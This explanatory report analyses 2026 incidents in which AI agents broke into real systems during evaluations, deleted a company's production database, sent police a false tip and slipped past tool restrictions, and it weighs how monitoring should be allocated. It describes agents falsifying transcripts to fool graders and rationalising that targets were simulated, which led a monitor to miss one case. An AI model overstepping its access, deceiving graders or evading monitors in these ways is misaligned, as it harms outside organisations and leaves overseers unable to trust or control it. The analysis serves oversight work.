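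Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. These failures need different remedies. Between 8 and 19 July, OpenAI did not see what the agents were doing, and wider monitoring could have fixed that. In late May and on 27 June, staff saw part of the agents' activity, but the information did not reach someone who both understood it and could stop the tests. In those cases, more monitoring would have given the same staff more alerts of the kind they had already decided not to act on.

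### Which agents OpenAI was watching

OpenAI did not run chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning text a model writes before acting, on the evaluations in which the incident occurred. It had used such monitors on many of its training runs for frontier models and on a significant majority of its internal coding agents' work. The level of oversight therefore depended on the setting, since the same model could have a reasoning monitor while it wrote code for an employee but not while it practised hacking.

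Coding agents were a reasonable priority because they work on OpenAI's own software and the company uses them constantly. But a coverage figure for coding agents alone, such as the one IT Brief UK reported, could not have revealed this gap. It excluded evaluations, so a company could come close to 100% while monitoring none of its tests.

OpenAI's network and account monitoring tools produced the alerts in June and July. Such tools can detect that a machine is behaving oddly but are less useful for explaining why. On 27 June, the staff who received the alert did not think the explanation was serious enough to end the test.

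The agents' reasoning was often much more explicit than their network traffic. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and considered going ahead anyway. Another called the activity on the message board "clearly infrastructure hacking" and decided against joining. A monitor reading this reasoning would not have had to infer bad intentions, because the agents had written that they were outside their task.

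Monitoring of this kind depends on accurate records, and the agents tried to falsify theirs to fool the scoring software. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and METR had not seen OpenAI's account when it published its own. OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, but a human reading a falsified transcript could still be misled.

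### Whether monitoring would have stopped the attack

After the incident, OpenAI checked how its reasoning monitors would have performed and concluded that the system it had deployed by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That warning would have been useful because the agents escalated quickly. Once they were running their own commands on a Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of machines, so someone who read the logs once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

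The finding is weaker evidence than a test on an unknown attack would be, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from this incident to make its monitoring better at recognising the behaviour. A monitor will usually do well on a case its designers have studied. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They did not examine the company's investigation or planned remedies, so the claim about the monitors rests on OpenAI's own work.

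Paging the security team would also not necessarily have stopped the attack. A simple calculation separates the steps:

chance of stopping an attack = chance a monitor is running × chance it flags the attack in time × chance staff stop the agents

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks in time and staff act on half of the alerts. The chance of stopping an attack this way is zero if no tests are monitored and 45% if all of them are. A perfect monitor would raise this only to 50%, while getting staff to act on 90% of alerts would raise it to 81%. These figures are invented, but after the decision of 27 June, OpenAI had good reason to work on getting staff to act on alerts as well as on monitoring the tests.

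OpenAI also tested how an agent's system prompt and harness affected its behaviour. The system prompt contains standing instructions, and the harness is the software that connects the model to tools and manages its work. The agents in ExploitGym had much simpler versions of both than OpenAI's products do. When OpenAI added the production versions, the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary in its technical report.

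If one agent in 100 would attack outside systems, a hundredfold reduction in that propensity would cut the expected number of attackers among 30,000 agents from 300 to 3. Three might still be too many, because the agents in July recruited one another. More than 50 joined the main message board within a few hours of one agent's first post. Harm could therefore fall by less than the propensity does, or by more if no agent ever started a board.

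The models' underlying ability was the same with and without the production system prompt. A rule based only on capability would therefore assign the same oversight in both cases, although a model without the prompt could be 100 times as likely to attack something.

OpenAI had deliberately left out many of its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure the most that its models could do, and a filter that blocks hacking would make a hacking test useless. But this justifies removing only the safeguards that interfere with the task. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person does not lower the agent's score unless somebody stops the run, so OpenAI could have monitored the models' reasoning while measuring their full ability.

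### OpenAI's capability-based rule

On 26 August, OpenAI announced a new requirement that reasoning monitors run on all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations, if the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the class of Astra, which OpenAI thought might have critical cyber capabilities, the requirement also covers every other workload in which the model can use tools.

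| Model | Training and evaluation with tools | Other work with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol | Rule does not apply | Rule does not apply |
| At least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitor required | Rule does not apply |
| Astra class | Monitor required | Monitor required |

OpenAI previously chose where to put its monitors based mainly on the setting. It now requires them for any test in which a sufficiently capable model uses tools. Both models in the July incident would have met that capability threshold, so the rule would have covered ExploitGym without anyone having to predict that this test was risky.

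For models at Sol's level, the monitoring requirement still depends on the setting. If OpenAI used one of them to book rooms and move meetings, the new rule would not require a monitor, because that work is neither training nor evaluation, though an Astra-class model doing the same job would need one. OpenAI includes the rule among its controls on research workloads, so OpenAI does not promise the same monitoring to a software company that runs an office assistant on an OpenAI model.

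The rule also applies only when a model has access to tools. OpenAI says it aims to extend reasoning monitors to all workloads in which a model is connected to tools. If it does, the capability threshold will no longer determine which agents have a monitor, though it could still determine how thorough the monitoring is.

Until then, the company has to decide which models are as capable as Sol, and its announcement includes no test for this. The comparison is easy for a larger successor that does better at everything, but harder for a specialised model that is better at hacking and worse at everything else. A model may also cross the threshold during training. Agents wrote their first messages to one another during training in May. To catch such behaviour early, a company would have to monitor a training run from the start if it expects the finished model to be above the threshold.

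OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff continued the test because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new procedure, if the monitor rated the alert as severe, they would be expected to pause the test unless they could establish in time that the alert was false. The company is also working on an automatic shutdown for cases where nobody responds.

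### Anthropic's tests on a partner's systems

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set that its first search had missed.

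All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, so these models, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to break out of anything to reach it.

| Model | What it did | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
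| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | No, it argued that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Yes, once it concluded that they were real |

The case involving Opus 4.6 dates from January 2026, so it went unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the other three dates from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had detected the activity. Anthropic found the incidents because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look and it had the records to search.

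Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a large effort since April to improve the company's security and its monitoring of internal agents. Anthropic admitted that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all." It had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

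Sampling is a poor way to find such rare events. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random 1% sample has about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has about a 47% chance. The reviewer must then recognise the problem, usually after the damage has happened. Mythos 5's malicious package was public for only about an hour.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had said they believed their surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that interpretation on 9 September, after a further search of roughly 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as severe. Anthropic had also rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Given clearer evidence that the systems were real, Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence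 was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, those that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. Its new offline monitors, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, caught every case except that of Mythos 5, where the model's arguments led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. OpenAI's monitors did well on agents that openly described their behaviour as unauthorised, but an agent that has convinced itself its actions are harmless leaves much less for a monitor to detect. Reasoning monitors therefore need to check what an agent says against what it does and what it can access.

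Anthropic's new controls depend more on the setting in which a model is used than OpenAI's do. During internal cybersecurity tests, a classifier checks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the test environment. It can block an action, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic has built a similar classifier for higher-risk training. It also asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a sealed sandbox, confirm that the task is solvable, state what is out of bounds and monitor the test continuously. These practices do not apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards.

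Anthropic concentrates on cybersecurity tests because they reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and because organisations run them many thousands of times. In the two-term model of expected harm, both the chance of an out-of-task action and the number of runs are high. This is a good argument for monitoring such tests first, but it requires somebody to know which settings are dangerous, and Anthropic's earlier list left out most evaluations. The company has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, which reduces its dependence on that list.

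### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI had a similar incident in late July, but it had given the agents internet access on purpose. It wanted to measure what models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, and the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

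| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real-world harm, though it said several had come close to doing so.

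The difference between Mythos 5 and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If both models were equally prone to such behaviour, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur about 1.7% of the time. That calculation treats the runs as independent, but some agents reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind. The other five models had no such cases, but they had only 44 runs combined, so their true combined rate could be as high as about 7%.

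Anthropic later recreated parts of its own incidents in simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. An oversight rule based on capability alone would not account for this difference.

AISI detected the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour. The out-of-scope actions had started three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring for the test and is now introducing it.

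AISI had judged the risk of allowing internet access acceptable with earlier models, but it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The task and the access had stayed much the same while the models improved. In that situation, a rule based on task stakes gives no reason to review the arrangements, whereas a capability threshold does. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

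AISI and Anthropic both published further analyses in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figure of nine runs out of 43 for Mythos 5. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies and warned that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

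### Whether the tests were a blind spot

At first sight, the incidents look like the failure that critics of a stakes rule predict. The assigned task was an exercise, and failing it would have done little more than put a wrong entry in a table of test results. But the models turned out to be able to cause great harm, and they were monitored less closely than in their other work. OpenAI described the tests as routine, and Anthropic conceded that a test with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk".

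But none of the three organisations has described a rule that ranked these tests as low-stakes. They knew they were telling strong models to break into computers, with some safeguards switched off. A stakes rule that considered the agents' goals could easily have placed the tests in a high tier. The calendar agent is a much harder case for such a rule because its job appears harmless, and these incidents provide little direct evidence about that case.

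OpenAI and Anthropic had relied on containment, which can justify lighter monitoring if it works. They mistakenly assumed that the agents had only the access they were meant to have. At Anthropic's partner, a configuration error that nobody had checked for gave the agents more access than intended. At OpenAI, the agents were good enough at hacking to extend their own access.

OpenAI's case shows that reachable harm is hard to estimate, because a capable agent may be able to extend its own access. Suppose a sandbox limits the damage from a test to $10,000, and an agent outside it could do $50 million of damage. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an agent gets out during the test, escapes add $50,000 to the expected harm, five times the most that agents could do inside the sandbox. The company should therefore estimate how likely the sandbox is to hold against the model it is testing, and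 repeat the estimate when the model improves.

Capability thresholds do not automatically solve this problem, because companies run these tests to find out which threshold a model has reached. If extra oversight begins only after the results are in, the tests run without it. Anthropic writes that it tests models before release because it does not yet know what they can do. A capability rule therefore needs a provisional level for untested models, for example by treating each new model as at least as capable as the strongest one before it.

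AISI's incident fits the idea of a blind spot better than the other two incidents do. The agents' access was open and known, they could have done a lot of harm, and the monitoring was general-purpose. Even in this case, AISI was less cautious because of its experience with weaker models, not because it thought the test was unimportant.

### The company's choices and the agents' autonomy

The researcher Ranjit Singh argues that OpenAI's choices, not the agents' autonomy, explain the breach of Hugging Face. Much of the company's own account supports him. OpenAI trained a model to be unusually persistent, gave it tasks that may have had no solution, and removed safeguards that could have made an attack far less likely. It had working reasoning monitors but did not use them on these tests. Its staff let the test continue on 27 June, and the company resumed testing on 7 July without understanding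 what the agents had been doing.

The agents' behaviour still explains part of what happened. OpenAI put many agents in the same position, and some read the message board and refused to join. AISI made the same choices for every model it tested, but Mythos 5 went out of bounds far more often than the others. An organisation that attributed everything to its own set-up would have no reason to expect such differences, and might assume that arrangements that worked with one model would work with the next.

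A model's propensities also depend partly on the choices a company makes in training it. OpenAI found that cheating, probing its infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication all became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. The training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Reasoning monitors covered many of OpenAI's training runs at the time, but the company measured these trends only in its review after the attack.

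Singh's view is most useful for deciding who should act. OpenAI could not count on 1,200 agents to restrain one another, but it could have put a monitor on the test or stopped it in June. AISI (2026) adopted a similar principle in October, writing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The principle is harder to apply outside a test, because agents often need access to real systems to do useful work.

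## Routine tasks with access to live systems

Two other incidents in 2026 resemble the calendar agent more than the cybersecurity tests do, because the agents' jobs looked harmless. In one, a small model invented and carried out everyday tasks on web pages. In the other, a coding agent did routine work in a company's test environment. Both agents could act on live systems, which real people were using.

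### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. In July 2026 Anthropic had it "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide that had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia Police Department.

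Haiku's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. Haiku wrote that it might have information about the case and had seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of a perpetrator. Haiku asked the police to contact it, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form.

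| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July, 11:27 p.m. | Haiku submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The third date is slightly uncertain. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) and the police both give 7 October, but Anthropic says in a note in its report that it shared the finding on 8 October. Anthropic and the police met that day, which may explain the difference.

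The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They saw no sign that anyone had breached their systems, but they called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators.

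The spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, kept the harm small. If the filter had let the tip through, detectives could have treated it as a witness's statement for up to 81 days. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a faster procedure for notifying outsiders would have saved nine days at most.

### The gap in Haiku's instructions

A list of forbidden actions protects only against dangers its author anticipated. Anthropic's list did include a general ban on "anything destructive", but Haiku had to decide whether a made-up tip counted. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

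A stricter instruction could have let Haiku fill in forms but not submit them. That would also have stopped it from searching many websites, because a search box is often a form. A monitor has to interpret the page to permit harmless submissions and block sensitive ones, because software that checks only the type of action may barely distinguish a newsletter sign-up from a police tip.

The tip also shows a weakness in the two-term model of expected harm. Haiku had been told to invent a task and perform it, and it did, so the harm belongs mostly in the first term, which covers task errors. But the stakes depended on which page came up, so anyone who thought of the job as writing examples would have underestimated them.

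Suppose one web page in 1,000 has a form where a false entry could do real harm. A designer who checks 100 random pages has about a 90% chance of seeing none of these forms, and may conclude that the task is safe. But an agent that visits 100,000 pages will come across about 100 of them. The designer therefore needs to judge the task by the most harm an agent could do on any page, rather than on a typical one.

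### How three rules would have treated the test

A stakes rule applied to the job description would have prescribed light oversight, since a bad example does almost no harm. A more careful stakes rule could have taken into account that the examples took place on real websites, but applying it would have meant reassessing the stakes on every page, which is close to monitoring every action.

A capability rule would also have prescribed light oversight. For example, OpenAI's August rule requires reasoning monitors on evaluations only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A similar rule at Anthropic would have exempted Haiku. A much older model could have written the false tip.

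This suggests that a rule to monitor only the strongest models would miss harm by weak ones. However, Anthropic does not say that Haiku's size had anything to do with the 72-day delay in discovery. The same report also describes unintended actions by some of the company's strongest models.

An access rule scales oversight to what an agent can reach in its deployment. It would have applied to Haiku because Haiku could send text to strangers through almost any open web form. Anthropic could then have used saved copies of the pages, blocked form submissions, or run a monitor that could stop them. Saved copies are the safest choice but the least realistic, since many websites do not work properly offline.

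Anthropic responded mainly by turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations, whatever the model, until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports this change. Anthropic has moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others. It is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, but acknowledges that alignment training alone is not yet enough.

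The company also built tools that blocked all the cases in its report in its tests. As with OpenAI's monitors after the Hugging Face attack, success on known cases is weaker evidence than success on new ones.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS, which sells software to car-rental businesses, rented its computing infrastructure from Railway, a cloud provider. On 24 April 2026, it was using Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had a routine job in staging, a separate environment where engineers test changes before customers get them.

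The next day the company's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent had used a single command to Railway to delete the production database, which holds the data customers rely on. The command also deleted the backups stored with the database, and the whole deletion took nine seconds.

An account on bubbles.town gives the sequence:

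1. The agent found that its credentials did not match what the staging environment expected.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway.
3. It searched for a token, a string of characters that authorises commands, and found one in a file unrelated to its job.
4. It used the token to delete the volume, which turned out to hold production data.

The token was meant for adding and removing custom web addresses, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. It worked on production as well as staging, and Railway did not ask for confirmation before deleting. Railway stored each volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups.

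TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes the set-up differently, reporting that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than strictly in a test environment. Both descriptions can be true, because the job was in staging but the agent could read a file containing a token that worked in production.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advises caution because some details of the story come from the agent itself. When Crane asked the agent to explain its actions, it listed the safety rules it had broken. A model can write a plausible but inaccurate explanation of why it acted. Railway's records could confirm which token the agent used and what it deleted, but not why.

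PocketOS got its data back. *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, responded publicly and helped restore data within an hour of joining the discussion. It also reports that it took 30 hours to get the business running again and that PocketOS expected a full reconstruction of the data to take weeks.

### The part played by the token

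Crane blames "systemic failures" at two vendors. He has a good case against Railway, because a token meant for managing web addresses should not be able to delete a database. But PocketOS left the token in a file the agent could read, and the agent looked for a way around a problem it could have reported. PocketOS, Railway and the agent could each have prevented the deletion.

The Verge reports that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed this kind of access. The incident is therefore a problem for an access rule as well as for a stakes rule. If PocketOS had set oversight by the access it thought the agent had, it would have listed a staging environment and concluded that light monitoring was enough.

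| Basis for the level of oversight | Haiku's web tasks | PocketOS's coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes of the job as described | Light | Light |
| Capability of the model | Light | Close |
| Access the operator intended | Close | Light |
| Access the agent really had | Close | Close |

Only the last row gives close oversight in both cases, and it is the hardest to apply. PocketOS would have had to search every file the agent could read for tokens and then find out what Railway allowed each token to do. The search is easy to automate, but the second step depends on accurate information from the provider. A company can avoid part of this work by giving the agent a separate machine with only the tokens it needs.

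A capability rule fits this case better than the Haiku case. Crane calls Opus 4.6 Anthropic's flagship, so a rule requiring companies to watch their strongest models closely would have covered this agent. But the capability thresholds in company policies and state laws place duties on developers such as Anthropic, not on customers such as PocketOS. Deleting a volume with a valid token takes one command, which a model far below any of those thresholds could send.

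Close oversight would have helped only if it worked before the command ran. Nine seconds is too short for a person to read an alert and intervene, and by then Railway had already received the command. A monitor could have paused the agent earlier, when it searched for a token. Railway could also have required a confirmation that the agent could not give itself. This would have had a similar effect without requiring any judgement about the agent's reasoning.

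This harm belongs almost entirely in the second term of the two-term model. The agent's job was in staging, where its worst mistake might have taken up an engineer's afternoon. If its token had been limited to web addresses, the agent could still have disrupted customers' access, but it could not have deleted their data.

### Strong models on ordinary research tasks

The police tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Others involved more capable models that found their own way into outside systems while working on ordinary tasks:

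- Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, and used it to copy the script's own code. The code had an injection flaw, which makes a program treat input as a command. Claude used the flaw to run commands on the server.
- Claude Mythos 5 read the settings file of a local government's property map and found working access tokens. It used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map.
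- During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the required fee.

Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task because of a restriction, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The agent at PocketOS seems to have done the same. The police tip is different because nothing was blocking Haiku.

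These cases partly support a capability rule. Haiku used a form that any visitor could fill in, while Mythos Preview turned a missing tool into control of a server, which takes skill. Two agents with the same internet connection can therefore differ in how much harm they can do, because the stronger one can find more ways in. The tokens are a less clear example, because PocketOS's agent also found and used one, and a token in a public file may take little skill to exploit.

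Anthropic could not have listed this access in advance, because it came from mistakes by a university and two government bodies. An organisation can record which tools and passwords it gives an agent, but not every flaw on the internet. Anyone writing an access rule for an agent with open internet access therefore has to assume that the agent can reach more than its operator knows about.

Restrictions on a tool may also fail. Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. An operator who uses such a limit to justify lighter monitoring should first check that the model cannot get around it.

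Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact, and considered them far less severe than its cybersecurity incidents. Its ban on live internet access would not cover all of them, because the statistics project was a researcher's internal use of Claude, not an evaluation. Anthropic is moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure with strong containment.

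### How common access to live systems is

*How are AI agents used?* (AISI, 2026) examines about 177,000 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools came from public collections of servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. AISI sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

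Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool use over the 16 months, a fivefold increase in their ratio to tools that only read or analyse. The ability to change things, which both Haiku and PocketOS's agent had, is therefore common and has become more so.

Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, which means much of the growth involved agents doing work like the PocketOS agent's. AISI found that most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, while some supported higher-stakes work such as financial transactions.

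These categories describe what a tool is for, which may understate the danger, as the PocketOS case shows. A tool that runs commands on an engineer's computer can delete a company's data if it has the wrong token, even though its stakes may seem moderate. To measure the harm each agent could do, researchers would also need to know which credentials it can find, and a public collection of tools does not contain that information.

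The study could also overstate access to live systems, because people may download a tool and never use it, or use it only on test data. But it could understate access too, because public collections leave out tools that companies build for themselves, which may connect to their most sensitive systems. The figures are good evidence that agents can increasingly take actions, but they do not show what share of agents have excessive permissions.

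### What published incidents cannot show about rates

The police tip and the PocketOS deletion show that such failures can happen. Their frequency is unknown because nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong, and many failures may never become public.

Suppose agents with access to live systems complete 100 million runs a year. If one run in 10 million causes serious damage and every case becomes public, there will be about 10 published incidents. If one run in a million causes serious damage but only a tenth of the cases become public, there will also be about 10. The rate of serious damage is ten times higher in the second case, but a reader of the news could not tell the two cases apart.

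Even when a company searches its own records, the incident rate depends on which runs it counts. Anthropic first found three incidents among about 141,000 cybersecurity runs, or one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first scan checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search ended with four incidents, or one in 2.3 million flagged transcripts and one in 120 million overall. Each rate is correct for the runs it counts, but only runs in which an agent could reach the internet are useful for estimating the danger of internet access.

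Anthropic published the results of this search 19 days before it discovered the police tip. The two findings are compatible, since a false tip is much less severe than breaking into a company's systems. But because the search was for severe incidents, its results can't be used to estimate how often minor ones occur.

Public databases can still depend on voluntary disclosure. The AI Incident Database's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) carries a news report about PocketOS, which was possible because Crane chose to publicise the deletion. Another founder might have restored the data quietly to avoid alarming customers. Anthropic also chose to disclose its cases. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, found the disclosure encouraging but said it underscored the need for independent verification.

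We also cannot tell from the incidents whether small models are more or less dangerous than large ones. Suppose a small model and a large one each cause five incidents, but the small model completes 50 million runs and the large one 5 million. The published counts would be the same, but the large model's incident rate would be ten times as high. A fair comparison would also require similar jobs and access, because companies may give their strongest models the hardest work and the most permissions.

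Companies could get better estimates by counting attempts as well as damage. For example, they could log every time an agent tries to use a credential that wasn't issued for its job, even if the attempt fails, and divide the total by the number of runs with the same model and similar access. Such attempts are probably much more common than deleted databases, so companies could compare models and settings without waiting for serious damage.

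## How to divide a limited monitoring budget

Organisations need a rule for allocating monitoring by task stakes or model capability only because some kinds of monitoring are expensive. An automated monitor can run on nearly everything an agent does, but people can read only a small part of it.

Suppose a monitor can read a run for 1 cent, while a reviewer paid $60 an hour takes ten minutes. For a million runs, the monitor would cost $10,000 and the reviewer $10 million. A company that can afford the monitor but not human review of every run can still monitor all its agents. It then needs a rule mainly to decide which runs a person should look at.

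### What a random sample finds

The simplest way to use reviewers is to give them a random sample of runs. Say they review a share s of all runs, and recognise a bad run with probability r when they see one. Each bad run then has a chance of s × r of coming to light, and the chance of catching at least one of n bad runs is:

1 − (1 − sr)^n

With s = 1% and r = 80%, reviewers have a 0.8% chance of catching any given bad run. If there are 100 bad runs, they have about a 55% chance of catching at least one. The table keeps r at 80% and varies s and the number of bad runs.

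| Share reviewed | 1 bad run | 10 bad runs | 100 bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 55% |
| 10% | 8% | 57% | More than 99.9% |
| 100% | 80% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Light sampling therefore finds frequent faults and misses rare ones. How much this matters depends on the harm each bad run does. With a 1% sample, the first catch comes on average at the 125th bad run (1 ÷ 0.008). The company's average loss by then is about $125 if each bad run is a misplaced meeting that costs $1, and $625 million if each is a leak that costs $5 million.

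The company can also set its review rate by the loss it is willing to accept. If each bad run costs h and the company wants to lose no more than L on average before the first catch, it must review at least h ÷ (r × L) of its runs. For the calendar agent with broad access, the company can limit losses from misplaced meetings to $1,000 by checking one run in 800. To limit losses from leaks to $10 million, it must check 62.5% of runs, which only an automated monitor could do. If it used the meeting rate for both, it would check for leaks one five-hundredth as often as it needs to.

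The formula assumes that each bad run has the same, independent chance of detection, but a monitor may detect some kinds of fault every time and others never. If it always detects 80% of the kinds of fault and never detects the rest, a 1% sample has only an 80% chance of uncovering a fault that occurs 1,000 times. The formula gives a chance above 99.9%. Sampling more runs would not uncover the remaining 20% of kinds, but a different monitor might.

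Developers estimate r by planting faults. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* describes collecting records of real work by coding agents, inserting failures from a library of more than 40 types, and comparing how well different monitors find them. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests that such measurements could inform how much and what kind of monitoring an agent needs. But the results apply only to the kinds of fault inserted and the agent tested. A monitor much weaker than the model it watches is less reliable, so a company that upgrades an agent should measure r again.

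### Screening in two stages

An organisation can also run a cheap check on everything and an expensive check only on what the first one flags. In its wider search for cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million of them, or about 1.9%, to Claude for closer review.

For N transcripts, the cost of such a search is:

cost = N × (cost of first check + share flagged × cost of second check)

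Anthropic has not published what the search cost. If the first check cost a hundredth of a cent per transcript and the second cost 10 cents, the search would have cost about $970,000, compared with $48 million for having Claude read every transcript. Almost all of the $970,000 would go to the second check, so making the first check cheaper would save little, but halving the number of transcripts it flags would nearly halve the total.

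The second stage can only find what the first stage passes on. An agent that damaged Anthropic's own systems without touching the internet might have left none of the signs the first scan was designed to detect. An organisation also has to collect the right transcripts before it can scan them. Anthropic initially overlooked one set because it relied on an AI-driven search so that it could disclose its incidents quickly.

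Two-stage screening can also work in real time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that takes over approving the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent can read files, and edit them inside the user's project, without a check. Other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, first go through a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the monitor reasons about it at length before deciding.

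Anthropic measured the errors on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real oversteps missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

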